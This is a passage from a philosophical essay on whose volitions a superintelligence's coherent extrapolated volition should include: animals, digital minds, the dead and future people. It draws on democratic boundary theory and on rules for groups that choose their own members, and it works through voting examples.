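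Under SCEV, the victims would have standing as soon as they existed. Moret thinks the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have, so a huge number of victims would almost certainly get the AI to stop. He likewise answers the worry that predators would vote for violence by pointing out that their prey would vote too. This answer is also relevant to Arbital's story of the ruling animals, because SCEV is meant to give all their subjects standing.

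He says only that the chance of such a catastrophe is not negligible, without estimating it. For illustration, suppose it is 1% with a human base and 0.1% with SCEV, and that the catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as a drawback that SCEV is sure to have. Reducing the risk is then worth 90 times as much as avoiding the drawback (0.009 × 10,000). With stakes this large, the argument holds even if SCEV lowers the probability only slightly, but it fails if SCEV raises the probability or leaves it unchanged.

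Moret is unsure that it would. His first doubt is about near misses. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and fail to detect that some were suffering. A mistake in the sign of its goal could lead it to pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. An AI with a less inclusive goal would have less reason to create those minds. If a botched SCEV had a 2% chance of ending like this, the calculation above would favour the human base.

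His second doubt is that some of the people with power over the project would strongly prefer a human base, and their reaction to an attempt at SCEV might leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried. He therefore claims only "pro tanto" reasons for SCEV, which count in its favour but which other reasons may outweigh. He concludes that it is unclear whether anyone should attempt it in practice. His first doubt, about near misses, seems more damaging because it concerns suffering on the same scale as the suffering SCEV is supposed to prevent.

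### How likely, how much and by which theory

Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, arguing that uncertainty favours inclusion because some chance of harming a being is worse than no chance, other things being equal. Yudkowsky had instead treated the possibility of being wrong about animals as a reason to leave them out.

However, each mind that joins the base reduces the influence of the minds already there, so a mistaken inclusion also does harm. The argument supports taking care not to hurt a creature that might be sentient, but taking such care doesn't by itself require giving the creature a vote.

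Somebody must also decide what chance of sentience counts as "non-negligible". Suppose eight billion humans prefer X to Y by 52% to 48%, a margin of 320 million. A trillion simple creatures all want Y, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient. If the AI multiplies each creature's vote by that chance, together their votes would count as much as those of one billion humans. With a threshold of 1%, the creatures are excluded and X wins, but with a threshold of 0.1%, they are included and Y wins. Scientists might one day agree on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, but no experiment could show which threshold is right.

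Weighting each creature by its chance of sentience is reasonable, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo has suggested a similar rule. The weight also depends on how strong the creature's interests are. By one estimate, there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each human. If an ant has a 10% chance of sentience and its wishes are a thousandth as strong as a human's, ants together still get 250 times humanity's weight. Probably either all ants are sentient or none are, so on these figures there is a 90% chance that the AI would be giving most of the weight to the wishes of creatures that feel nothing.

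The theory of sentience matters most for digital minds. On some theories, only living bodies can have experiences, while on others, any system that processes information in the right way can. A trillion digital workers would have almost no weight on the first kind of theory but could outvote everyone else on the second. A superintelligence might settle the dispute, but it is hard to be confident that it would, because people also disagree about what would count as evidence.

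The definition also excludes some minds. An AI with elaborate plans but no feelings would have no standing under SCEV, even though plans and preferences are what a volition procedure extrapolates. Moret's reason for drawing the line at good and bad experiences is defensible, because most ethicists accept that having them is sufficient for mattering morally. Whether it is also necessary is a further moral question.

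### Whether a squirrel has a volition

Moret thinks that every sentient being has a volition, even if it has no view about how the universe should go, because it at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones. To extrapolate a squirrel's volition, for example, his AI would build a model of the squirrel's mind, change the model so that it knew more and had thought for longer, and find out what the changed model preferred, all without altering the squirrel itself. He admits that nobody has any idea what that would be. But humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions unaided either, so he doesn't think the squirrel's inability to reflect disqualifies it from being included.

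Extrapolating a person still differs from extrapolating a squirrel. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so a person's own ideals guide the changes. Fred wishes he were less hateful, so his model becomes less hateful. A squirrel presumably has no wishes about what kind of thinker to become, so someone else would have to choose whether the cleverer squirrel was gentle or ruthless. The volition might depend more on that choice than on the squirrel. In Yudkowsky's terms, the result would have enormous spread, and his rules would give it little weight on most questions.

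A nematode, a worm that in one well-studied species has 302 neurons, is harder still. Behaviour is an uncertain guide to what simple animals want, so we can't assume that a nematode's volition is whatever it already does, even if there is little in it to change. Fish look very good at pursuing their own survival in the rivers where they evolved, but in a tank they do things that kill them, because evolution fitted their behaviour to the river. If we infer a fish's goals from how it behaves in the river, we may be describing the goals of its genes, much as the idea of growing up belongs to a baby's genes and parents more than to the baby.

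None of this casts doubt on a suffering animal's wish for the suffering to stop, which needs hardly any extrapolation. The argument from astronomical suffering depends only on that wish, so it still holds even if squirrels have no volition about distant galaxies. In that case, however, it supports counting only that wish, not giving animals a vote on everything.

### Everyone affected

Democratic theorists face a similar difficulty, which they call the boundary problem, in deciding who should take part in a decision for it to count as democratic. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost completely neglected the question. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2005), gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland. The voters could be the people of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom, or of the United Kingdom and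 the Irish Republic together. A unionist and a nationalist can both be dedicated democrats and still reject each other's choice of electorate.

Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes three main answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives it to those subject to the decision, and the affinity principle gives it to people with national, social or cultural ties. Choosing living humans as the base looks most like applying the affinity principle, with the species in place of the nation.

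In *All-Affected Principle*, Archon Fung and Sean Gray present the principle as an alternative to assuming a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Arrhenius's examples show its appeal. Icelanders have no stake in what schools teach in Waco, Texas, but they do have a stake in the teachers' hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer. Swedish law doesn't bind the Danes, but a Swedish nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen could affect them. A superintelligence could affect everyone, so the principle seems to suit it.

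Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that nobody could apply the principle. Before the affected people can vote on an issue, someone has to decide who they are. If that decision must also be democratic, the people it affects should make it, but someone has to identify them first. Baum found the same circularity in CEV, and using a principle to choose whom to include seems only to move it to an earlier decision.

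Arrhenius replies that whom a decision affects should be settled by investigation, not by another vote. The answer depends on the consequences of each option and on a correct account of people's interests. He compares this with utilitarians, who don't choose their theory of well-being by asking which one would maximise well-being. He adds that the regress would end anyway once everybody was included. The first reply seems right, and it helps CEV's designers, who could write "everyone affected" into the AI and let it find out who that is, much as they could with "every sentient being".

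They would still have to supply the account of interests. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether the principle covers any interest or only especially significant ones. Suppose a trillion members of a distant alien civilization mildly dislike the fact that humans exist. If a dislike counts as an interest, and each alien's is a hundredth as strong as a human's wish to live, the aliens' total is 10 billion against our 8 billion, so the AI should get rid of us. Most people would say that such a dislike shouldn't count, or shouldn't count against someone's life, but that is a moral judgement.

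### Actually or possibly affected

There is also a second circle, which investigation alone can't break. Arrhenius imagines the United States choosing between two sites for an atmospheric nuclear test. Fallout from a test in the Nevada desert would harm only Americans. If the test were held by the Mexican border, the wind would carry the fallout away and harm only Mexicans. Arrhenius invented the case to show what is wrong with letting only citizens vote, since Americans would choose the border and Mexicans would have no say.

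The case is also a problem for a rule that gives votes to the people actually affected. If the test takes place at the border, those people are Mexicans, who would have voted for Nevada, and if it takes place in Nevada, they are Americans, who would have voted for the border. Neither choice satisfies the rule, because the people entitled to decide would have chosen the other site.

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), considers the "actually affected" version incoherent because who is affected depends on the decision itself. He would instead include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, compared with the status quo. Americans and Mexicans would then vote together, and the result could not change who had been entitled to vote.

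The drawback is that the list becomes very long. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. This problem seems worse for a superintelligence than for a government. A town council's options affect a limited number of people, whereas a superintelligence could fill other galaxies with almost any kind of mind. Everyone alive is possibly affected, and if coming into existence counts as being affected, so is every mind that could ever exist.

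Designers could shorten the list by limiting what the AI may do, since an AI that could only stop paperclip machines would possibly affect far fewer minds. But if the designers set the agenda first, they make a large decision on behalf of people who have no say in it. David Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues for settling together who decides, where the decision applies and which issues are on the agenda. *Proximity Principle Adieu* argues that the all-affected and all-subjected principles determine who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, but that other principles must determine which matters those are.

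### Whether we affect future people at all

Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), considers an argument meant to refute the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. The argument is that our decisions affect future people, who can't take part. He answers that we do not affect them, at least beyond the first few generations.

Tännsjö divides future people into three kinds. Necessary people will exist whichever way a decision goes, actual people will exist because of it, and merely possible people would have existed if it had gone differently. Major policies alter whom people marry and when they have children, and so who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that after three centuries there might be nobody in a community who would have been born whichever of two policies was chosen. Tännsjö concludes that there are hardly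 any necessary people in the distant future. Actual people would not have been better off under another policy, because they would not have existed, and merely possible people cannot be affected because they never exist.

A common objection is that future people, whoever they are, will have an interest in our storing nuclear waste safely. Tännsjö replies that if we store it badly, any particular future person with a life worth living should be glad we did, since otherwise someone else would have lived instead. He accepts that storing it badly may be wrong, though it would not be wrong for anyone in particular.

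This is much harder to accept when the lives are miserable. Tännsjö grants that people with lives not worth living would protest at having been created, but he denies that creating them affects them, because otherwise they would never have existed. On this account, the victims of Yudkowsky's selfish majority would have no standing when the AI decided whether to permit their creation and torture. They would gain a claim only once they existed and further decisions could affect them. That looks like a good reason to use a broader sense of "affect".

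Alan Carter, in *Can We Harm Future People?* (2001), argues that such reasoning holds only if we fail to view moral agents as individuals. Tännsjö partly agrees, because someone could hide a can of poisoned food that kills whoever finds it many generations later, and that person might well have existed anyway. He thinks such cases hardly matter for large political decisions. They might matter more for a superintelligence, which could arrange many events centuries in advance that change nothing until they happen.

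Suppose that creating someone does affect them. Tännsjö imagines a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If only the people who will actually exist can vote, each population approves of the policy that creates it. Two electorates are therefore consistent with the decisions they would make, whereas in the nuclear test there were none. If all the possible people have equal votes, the eleven billion win, which Tännsjö thinks is clearly the wrong answer.

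He tries weighting each person by what they stand to gain or lose, with never existing as the zero point. If a very happy life is worth 100 and a barely worthwhile one is worth 1, the ten billion very happy people have a total of 1,000 billion, and the eleven billion people with barely worthwhile lives have a total of 11 billion. The happy population wins, but it would lose to more than a trillion barely worthwhile lives. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it as a total utilitarian, someone who thinks we should maximise the sum of well-being. People with other moral views would want other weights.

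The all-affected principle gives standing either to almost nobody in the distant future or to an unlimited number of possible minds, depending on how one word is interpreted. Even if we had a list of future people, we would still have to work out how to speak for them. *Public deliberation and the inclusion of future generations* names pluralism as an obstacle, along with the fact that who will exist depends on our choices. An AI that could predict individual volitions might cope with disagreement, but it would still need to know whose volitions to predict.

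Tännsjö advises against adding up interests when deciding about the distant future. He would have living people vote on what they think is morally right. He relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, and larger groups do better. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Arrhenius points out that this view of democracy makes competence, rather than being affected, the natural test for inclusion. The view would suit a defender of CEV who believed that there are correct moral answers and that extrapolation makes people good at finding them.

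### What a principle can do

Adopting a principle publicly restrains designers. A team that has committed to including every sentient being can't quietly drop cattle after predicting that including them would lead to an outcome it dislikes, because others can compare the list with the rule. This addresses the worry that designers will choose the base for its result, but only if the team commits before it makes its predictions.

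It also has to commit to the details. A team free to include or exclude each of five groups had up to 5 bits of influence in Yudkowsky's measure. Choosing one of four general principles gives it only 2 bits. But if it can also choose among four thresholds and two ways of setting weights, it has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions and is back to 5 bits. As before, this is an upper limit.

People can also choose a principle for its expected results. Guarding against catastrophe is a much better motive than wanting one's favourite future, but Moret's case for SCEV still depends partly on what its members would want. His argument from astronomical suffering relies on a prediction that the victims would vote to end their suffering.

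Tännsjö suggests that fifteen people picked at random could choose, by majority, the people who will write a constitution. A lottery would prevent anyone from selecting those fifteen for their opinions. Someone would still have to decide who is entered in the lottery, and a lottery among living adults leaves out squirrels and people who don't exist yet.

Many people reject these principles, and Moret accepts that most would probably not vote for equal consideration of non-humans. He replies that calling SCEV undemocratic assumes that only humans have a claim to representation. A superintelligence could affect every sentient being, so under the all-affected principle every sentient being has such a claim. This reply defends the first principle by appealing to the second, and it will not persuade someone who thinks that only beings capable of making and keeping agreements can have political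 claims.

Moret also points out that people choosing a base in earlier centuries would have excluded many powerless humans, and that they would have done better to follow the best moral reasons than what seemed acceptable at the time. But those people would have thought they were following the best reasons. A principle about who has standing is itself a short moral code, which Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to write into the AI. If the principle wrongly leaves a group out, only the minds already on the list can correct the mistake.

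## Starting with living humans and letting them extend the list

Yudkowsky's own proposal depends on members correcting mistakes of that kind. The programmers start with the people who are alive when the AI begins work. If those people, once extrapolated, would decide that another being belongs in the base, renormalization adds it. In his 2004 example, the programmers would leave out chimpanzees, and humanity's billions would decide by majority volition whether to extend citizenship to them in the next round.

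The first list, B₀, is then all living humans. The sequence of lists settles when it reaches a self-confirming base, meaning one whose members, when asked who should be in it, choose the same base again. The programmers need to make only one fairly modest choice, and they can leave harder ones, such as how likely an ant is to feel anything, to people who know more and have thought for longer.

Instead of using CEV, AI developers currently write something more like a list of virtues for the AI to uphold, according to the forum essay *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The essay contrasts CEV with the constitution that the company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and criticizes the developers' approach for locking in values. Renormalization is meant to prevent lock-in by letting the people in the base revise everything,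 including the base, but whether it succeeds depends on how they would vote.

### Three arguments for a short first list

Arbital replies separately to people who would include all mammals, all sapient beings anywhere, or everyone who has died, but it gives much the same three arguments each time.

According to the correction argument, the base can later correct a wrongful exclusion, but perhaps not a wrongful inclusion. For example, if a supermajority of volitions decides that extrapolating the dead physicist Leo Szilard would be nice or just, the AI can add him.

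The strangeness argument is that unfamiliar minds might want things that we would regret giving them, as in the story of the uplifted animals. Arbital suspects that many sapient beings elsewhere have volitions as alien as an ichneumon wasp's. (The young of these wasps eat other insects alive.)

The agreement argument is that "everyone alive" is an obvious place to stop arguing, because it includes everyone in the current political process and nobody outside it can object. Arbital admits that some of the dead did contribute. One example is I. J. Good, a statistician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. So the argument excludes the dead because they can't object now, whatever they did earlier.

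| Left off the first list | Could the base add them later? | Might their volitions be alien? | Can they object now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other mammals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sapient beings elsewhere | Yes | Yes, perhaps extremely | No |
| The dead | Yes | Less than the others | No |
| Living people outside the project | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

The last row is a problem for the first two arguments because both could also justify excluding everyone but the project's contributors. Arbital acknowledges this about the correction argument. The contributors could say that they might be wrong to include everyone else, and that their own volitions will do so if it turns out to be a good idea. Only the agreement argument gives a reason to include living strangers but not chimpanzees.

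Arbital also considers a way around the strangeness argument, which is to run a CEV that includes animals first and fall back to a humans-only CEV if the contributors' check rejects the result. It answers with the agreement argument again. That seems to concede that the strangeness argument isn't decisive, since the check would catch a world of tyrannical animals about as well as a world of tyrannical humans.

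### By whose standard leaving someone out is a mistake

The correction argument relies on a particular theory of ethics. Arbital says that if humanity's extrapolated volitions don't decide to include mammals, then including them "wasn't right", which undermines the case for doing it from the start. This follows if "right" just means what an idealized version of oneself would want. On that theory, a fully informed humanity that agreed about animals' standing couldn't be wrong about it.

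The theory is about individuals, though. On Arbital's account, what a person means by "right" depends on the extrapolated volition of that person's own brain. Suppose ten people know everything relevant and have thought for as long as they like, but six still want to keep animals off the list and four want them on it. When one of the four calls the exclusion wrong, she is saying something true in her own sense of the word, so being outvoted by the six doesn't show that she was mistaken.

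So the argument works only where human volitions converge. Where they don't, Arbital appeals to fairness, saying that the programmers have no special reason to listen to the four. A critic who thinks that moral facts don't depend on anyone's volition can object more simply that an all-human base might be wrong about animals forever.

### What can be undone

The correction argument rests on a more general idea, that the first version of the procedure shouldn't contain steps that are hard to reverse. Yudkowsky applies this idea to a rival proposal, under which the AI would give each person what that person's own extrapolated volition wants, with no collective decision. He thinks this might be a good place to end up but a bad place to start. A collective volition can decide to break up into individual ones, but individual volitions have no way to redesign the rules that divide them and govern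 how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules exactly right the first time. He calls the move from collective to individual a "one-way hatch", and says he would start with individuals if the hatch opened the other way.

He slightly overstates this, because individuals could all agree to pool their volitions. But if nobody may be overruled, one refusal would prevent this. Among eight billion people, about eight would refuse even if the rate were only one in a billion, so in practice he seems to be right.

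The individual procedure also needs a definition of an individual before it can begin. Yudkowsky's example is whether chimpanzees count as individuals, a question that a collective volition could settle later.

The same defense does not justify starting with living humans, because it favors starting with one person even more strongly. The defense is that a small base can vote to grow, while the members of a large base are unlikely to vote themselves out, so starting small looks safer. One person could admit everyone else, and everyone else would almost certainly never hand the future back to that person, so a base of one keeps the most options open. Nobody in this debate wants a base of one, because that person might not admit anyone, and a base of eight billion people might not admit chimpanzees either.

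### A moral choice or a coalition

Much depends on the agreement argument, and in 2025 commenters on *Moral Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what kind of argument it is. The post relays Ronen Bar's proposal that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings. The poster had always assumed that an AI aligned with humans would look after animals because humans care about them, but now worried that it might ignore factory farms because many humans do.

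One commenter, Julian Bradshaw, replied that CEV's one serious problem is that only humans get to be a source of values. He asked readers to imagine a society of thinking, feeling beings, only a quarter of them human. He thought it would be clearly wrong for the AI in charge to treat the other three quarters as secondary. He would include beings roughly as sophisticated as humans, but he doubted that many people would want a mollusc to have equal weight.

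Another commenter, Habryka, thought this confused morality with game theory. On his view, each person would ideally like the AI to follow only their own values, which already include any concern they have for animals. People share the base with others because they need their cooperation to build the AI. Animals are left out because nobody needs their cooperation, which implies nothing about how much they matter. When someone objected that CEV's supporters don't usually describe it as a bargain, he quoted Arbital's reply about avoiding a fight over who rules the world.

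The objector's other point, which was harder to answer, was that if the base is a bargain, people with more power should get more weight. The staff of AI companies and heads of state would then be heavily over-represented. The objector knew of no bargain that had ended with equal weight for everyone in the world. Habryka answered that people are most likely to converge on equal weight, that democracies already come fairly close to it, and that complicated deals are more likely to collapse into a race. Someone else replied that democracies don't hold referendums on firing nuclear weapons. Another commenter thought states had empowered their citizens mostly because educated, free workers were economically valuable, which may not always be true.

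Choosing whom to include on moral grounds can produce a different list from choosing by bargaining power. Newborn babies and uncontacted tribes have no bargaining power, yet Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems more callous than ignoring the dead, the relatives of those left out might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. Heads of state have enormous bargaining power, yet they get one share each. Powerful AI systems might also have bargaining power, and Habryka allows in a footnote that people may need to cooperate with them too. On his account, such systems could have a claim to standing before chimpanzees did, whether or not they could feel anything.

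The base of living humans with equal weights therefore combines a moral commitment to equality with a boundary that bargaining helps to explain. Bargaining alone wouldn't produce it. There is still a practical case for it. One commenter imagined vegans insisting on including animals, ancestor worshippers the dead, longtermists future people and others trees, each refusing to join otherwise. Nobody would then agree on anything, and the powerful would decide. If that is the likely alternative, someone who cares about animals has good reason to accept the simple list. This doesn't show that the list is fair to animals, and Habryka doesn't claim that it is.

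He would rather leave the question until people are much wiser, and sees no reason to settle it irreversibly now. Bradshaw worried that by then it might be too late. Other beings could become sources of values only if humanity's volition chose to promote them, which he thought possible but not guaranteed.

### Whether the starting list washes out

Habryka and Bradshaw could both be satisfied if every reasonable first list led to the same final list. An example with ten people shows why the final lists might differ.

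Suppose that B₀ is ten humans, and that they vote 6 to 4 against admitting five animals, so the base stays at ten. If the programmers had included the five animals from the start, and all five wanted to stay, the vote would be 9 to 6 in favour of keeping them, and the base would stay at fifteen. Both bases are self-confirming, even though the ten humans have the same opinions in each case.

More generally, let d be the humans' margin against admission (here 6 − 4 = 2) and n the number of newcomers, all of whom want to be in. Under majority rule, the first list decides the last one whenever

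0 < d < n.

If d is negative, the humans admit the newcomers anyway. If d is greater than n, even a base that includes the newcomers votes them out. In a small case like the example, two changes of mind would be enough to make the starting list irrelevant, and extrapolation might well change two minds in ten. If two of the six humans opposed changed sides, the ten humans would admit the animals by 6 to 4. If two of the four in favor changed sides instead, the base of fifteen would expel the animals by 8 to 7.

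Removing newcomers becomes harder as they become more numerous. The margin against them can't exceed the number of humans, so a group that outnumbers humanity and unanimously wants to stay can't be removed once it is included. If ants had equal votes from the start and volitions on the subject (both very doubtful), even a unanimous humanity couldn't remove them, whereas a bare human majority could keep them out if they weren't included at the start.

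The rule for changing the list matters too. Yudkowsky's discussion of chimpanzees refers to a majority, while Arbital's discussion of Szilard refers to a supermajority. The table shows the final size of the base, with the same ten humans and five animals, when a change needs the votes of more than half of the current members and when it needs at least two thirds.

| Humans who favour including the animals | Majority rule, start with 10 | Majority rule, start with 15 | Two-thirds rule, start with 10 | Two-thirds rule, start with 15 |
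|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 or 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 or more | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The starting list matters under majority rule if three, four or five humans favour the animals, and under the two-thirds rule if any number from one to six do. A supermajority requirement therefore makes the programmers' first choice more important, even though it seems cautious. Yudkowsky worried about a version of this problem, that demanding too much agreement would make it hard to move away from the programmers' first solution.

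He also allows for several "self-consistent attractors", or stable end states. A commenter on the forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* goes further and asserts that human values have no single attractor on reflection, though nobody can yet check this.

Yudkowsky suggests that a CEV might survey the possible starting points and end points and see whether humane philosophers would think one was obviously best. But someone has to choose the philosophers, and that choice can change the answer. The ten humans prefer the base of ten by 6 to 4, while the fifteen prefer the base of fifteen by 9 to 6. The survey therefore helps only if one end point looks best from every starting point.

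If several end points remain, each the best by its own standard, his answer is "okay. Whatever", so long as we end up in a nice place to live. This is reasonable when nobody much minds the differences between the end points. It is less reassuring here, because one of the two bases might be a nice place to live for only ten of the fifteen.

Being self-confirming is therefore weak evidence that a base is the right one. An all-male electorate that votes to stay all-male is self-confirming, and so is a dictator who would reappoint himself. A base that isn't self-confirming has been rejected by its own members, so failing the test is stronger evidence against a base than passing is evidence for it.

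### Bases that shrink

Renormalization can also remove people. Yudkowsky accepted that a selfish 80% might exclude the other 20% from the procedure. If that 80% then voted as a block, the smaller base would be self-confirming too.

Foresight gives minorities some protection against this. Suppose ten people belong to three factions, A with four members, B with two and C with four. A and B would like to expel C, and have the votes to do it, 6 to 4. But A could then expel B by 4 to 2. If B's members foresee this, they will vote with C, and the first expulsion will fail by 6 to 4. Extrapolated people are supposed to have this foresight. The protection disappears when nobody in the majority would be expelled next, as in Yudkowsky's case where 80% form one coherent unit.

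Arbital's proposal includes a fallback that shrinks the base. If the contributors' volitions reject the result of everyone's CEV, the AI tries again with all living humans, but discards any extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, wouldn't extrapolate other people's volitions or care about their welfare. The justification is that someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others has no grounds for complaint when others act without regard for him.

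This filter answers the selfish majority well, but its result still depends on who counts as "others". If only humans count, all ten people in the example pass and the animals stay out. If animals count too, and refusing to extrapolate them is enough to fail, the filter removes the six people who voted against them. The remaining four then admit the animals, and the base becomes four humans and five animals. The designers would therefore settle the animals' standing when they define "others".

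### Groups that choose their own members

Economists and mathematicians have studied self-chosen groups, though not with superintelligence in mind. *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (2019) describes the problem as Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein set it up in their 1997 paper "Who is a J?". Everyone in a society has an opinion about which people, themselves included, belong to a group called the Js, and a rule turns these opinions into one list. Under the liberal rule, anyone who considers himself a J is a J. Under the dictatorial rule, one person decides who is a J. Under the oligarchic rule, a particular set of people decides, and *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* (2019) adds that they must all agree.

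Starting with living humans looks most like Kasher and Rubinstein's oligarchy, except that there would be eight billion oligarchs and they would need a majority or supermajority rather than unanimity. The liberal rule would admit every mind that considered itself a member, including one that wanted only paperclips.

Samet and Schmeidler (2003), in *Between liberalism and democracy*, study rules that lie between the liberal rule and majority decision. Each of these "consent rules" is defined by two whole numbers, s and t, both at least 1. A person who considers herself qualified is accepted if at least s people, including her, agree. A person who considers herself unqualified is left out if at least t people, including her, agree. With s = t = 1, everyone decides their own case. If the number of people, N, is odd and s = t = (N + 1)/2, the majority decides. The sum s + t can't exceed N + 2,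 because otherwise a person could lose her place by coming to consider herself qualified.

Samet and Schmeidler show that the consent rules are the only rules that satisfy three conditions: extra support must never cause anyone to lose their place, whether someone qualifies must depend only on opinions about that person, and the rule must treat everyone alike whatever their names.

In the society of fifteen, each animal has nine supporters (four humans and five animals), so it qualifies if s is 9 or less. The animals are therefore included under a simple majority, where s is 8, but excluded if s is 10. The theorem greatly reduces the number of rules that a fair-minded designer has to consider, but it takes the fifteen as given. If the society consists of only the ten humans, the animals' opinions are not counted and whether they qualify is never considered. The condition of treating everyone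 alike doesn't cover them, because it applies only to those already in the society.

Its second condition also fits CEV poorly, because members of a volition procedure may care who else is being admitted. For example, someone might accept cattle or wolves but not both.

Other rules build the list in rounds, which is closer to renormalization. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (2022) describes two, one starting with the people everyone accepts and the other with the people who accept themselves. In each later round, anyone accepted by at least one current member can join. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (2022) describes a stricter procedure from Kasher and Rubinstein, in which newcomers must accept themselves and be accepted by everyone in the current round.

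Requiring unanimous consent instead of one sponsor can greatly change who joins the list. In both cases, the list starts with the ten humans. One human accepts chimpanzees, the chimpanzees accept monkeys, and the monkeys accept squirrels. If one sponsor is enough, squirrels join in the third round even if all ten humans oppose them. If newcomers need unanimous consent, a single human objection keeps the chimpanzees out, and the monkeys and squirrels are never considered. Programmers who leave the later lists to humanity still have to write the admission rule, which can matter as much as the starting list.

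### When members can see how newcomers will vote

These rules treat people's opinions as fixed, but in practice, members will think about how newcomers would vote. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 2001) examines this in a model of clubs and learned societies. The founders and the candidates are fixed, and the club lasts for a known number of rounds, each starting with an election. Members can vote for as many candidates as they like, a single vote is enough to admit a candidate, and nobody leaves. Members care only about who is in the club with them and for how long. In the simplest version, each friend in the club adds 1 per round to a member's payoff and each enemy subtracts slightly more than 1.

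Barberà and colleagues show that a member can do better by waiting to admit a friend, even though each member can bring in all their friends immediately. Suppose that Ruth founds a club that will last for two rounds. Her friend Omar would like to bring in two friends of his own, both of them Ruth's enemies. If she admits him in the first round, she gains 1 in that round. In the second round he brings in his friends, and she gains 1 for Omar but loses slightly more than 2 for them, which leaves her total slightly below zero. If she waits until the second round to admit him, her total is 1, because Omar has no later election in which to bring in his friends.

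More surprisingly, Barberà and colleagues find cases in which members do best by voting for their enemies. They prove that, if preferences add up in the right way, two-round games of this kind always have an equilibrium, apart from borderline cases, in which nobody needs to randomize and nobody could gain by changing plans at any point. But the outcomes that members would jointly prefer are often not stable in this sense.

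Much of the model doesn't carry over to CEV. A single vote wouldn't be enough to admit a species, and a base can expel members. But Ruth's reason for delaying does carry over, and it may be stronger. Her last round is safe because Omar can't vote after it. A procedure that can always renormalize has no last round. In a club that never closed, admitting Omar would give Ruth one good round followed by endless bad ones, so she would never admit him.

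Ruth also has to give Omar a vote to enjoy his company. Members of a volition procedure don't face this constraint, because they can have the AI take very good care of chimpanzees without giving chimpanzees standing. People who love animals but are nervous about what animals would vote for can therefore get most of what they want from a humans-only base, which makes them less likely to vote to widen it.

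Under majority rule, people can likewise have a reason to admit minds they dislike. In the earlier example, ten humans oppose admitting the animals by 6 to 4. Now three digital minds that would vote for the animals are also up for admission. Only two humans like the digital minds, and both oppose the animals. If everyone votes according to whether they like the digital minds, the digital minds lose by 8 to 2. But if the four humans who favour the animals vote for the digital minds despite disliking them, the digital minds get in by 6 to 4, and the animals win the next round by 7 to 6. The two humans who like the digital minds may foresee this and vote against them, in which case the digital minds lose by 6 to 4 and neither group gets in. It is therefore hard to tell from the vote what anyone thinks of the digital minds.

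A designer could try to have the AI ignore such calculations. Arbital does something like this in its check by the contributors. If an extrapolated person worries about being checked, the AI deletes the worry and extrapolates them without it. This seems less suitable here, because a newcomer's votes are one of the main effects of admitting it. Members who couldn't take those votes into account would be voting in ignorance, which extrapolation is supposed to remove.

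Waiting has an advantage over including everyone at the start, because programmers can only guess what a chimpanzee's extrapolated volition would be, whereas an AI could work it out and take it into account when extrapolating the humans' vote on admission. But this knowledge also creates a deeper difficulty, because informed members could use it to protect the outcome they prefer. Suppose that seven of ten humans favour outcome X and three favour Y. If the seven care mainly about X, they will admit groups that also favour X and refuse groups large enough to change the result to Y. The base may then grow a great deal while V(B₁) remains the same as V(B₀). Programmers who picked members in this way would be choosing the base for its result, and it is not obviously better for a majority of humanity to do so.

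Admission changes the outcome only if enough existing members would rather be fair than get their way, or if they don't much mind losing. Men voted to give women the vote, for example, though some of them must have expected to lose elections because of it. But women could also argue, march and refuse to cooperate, while chimpanzees would depend entirely on the members' sense of fairness.

Chimpanzees are an easy case in at least one respect, because they already exist and the members can find out what they are like before deciding whether to let them in. This fits the assumptions of Barberà and colleagues, who fix their candidates at the outset, and of the rules for deciding who is a J, which begin with a known society.

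## Minds whose existence depends on the decision

Digital minds that nobody has built yet don't fit those assumptions. An AI deciding whether to build some can't wait until they exist to consider whether to include them in the extrapolation, because they will exist only if it decides to build them.

The AI can identify animals or strangers before it asks what they want, however little anyone knows about them. But if it includes choice-dependent minds, its decision partly determines which minds are meant to guide that decision.

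Let L(x) be everyone who will exist if the AI takes option x, and V(L(x)) the option those minds would choose. The AI can't know which L(x) is the real list until it has chosen, but it can test each option for consistency by checking whether V(L(x)) = x. Exactly one option might pass this test, but several might, or none.

### The non-identity problem

Such minds are common, since large policies change who is born. Tännsjö's example of badly stored nuclear waste is a case of what Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the non-identity problem. *Persons in Prospect* illustrates it with people in the twenty-second century who walk to work and read by candlelight because we wasted resources. They can't complain that we should have saved resources for them, because if we had turned down our heating and showered less often, other people would have been born instead.

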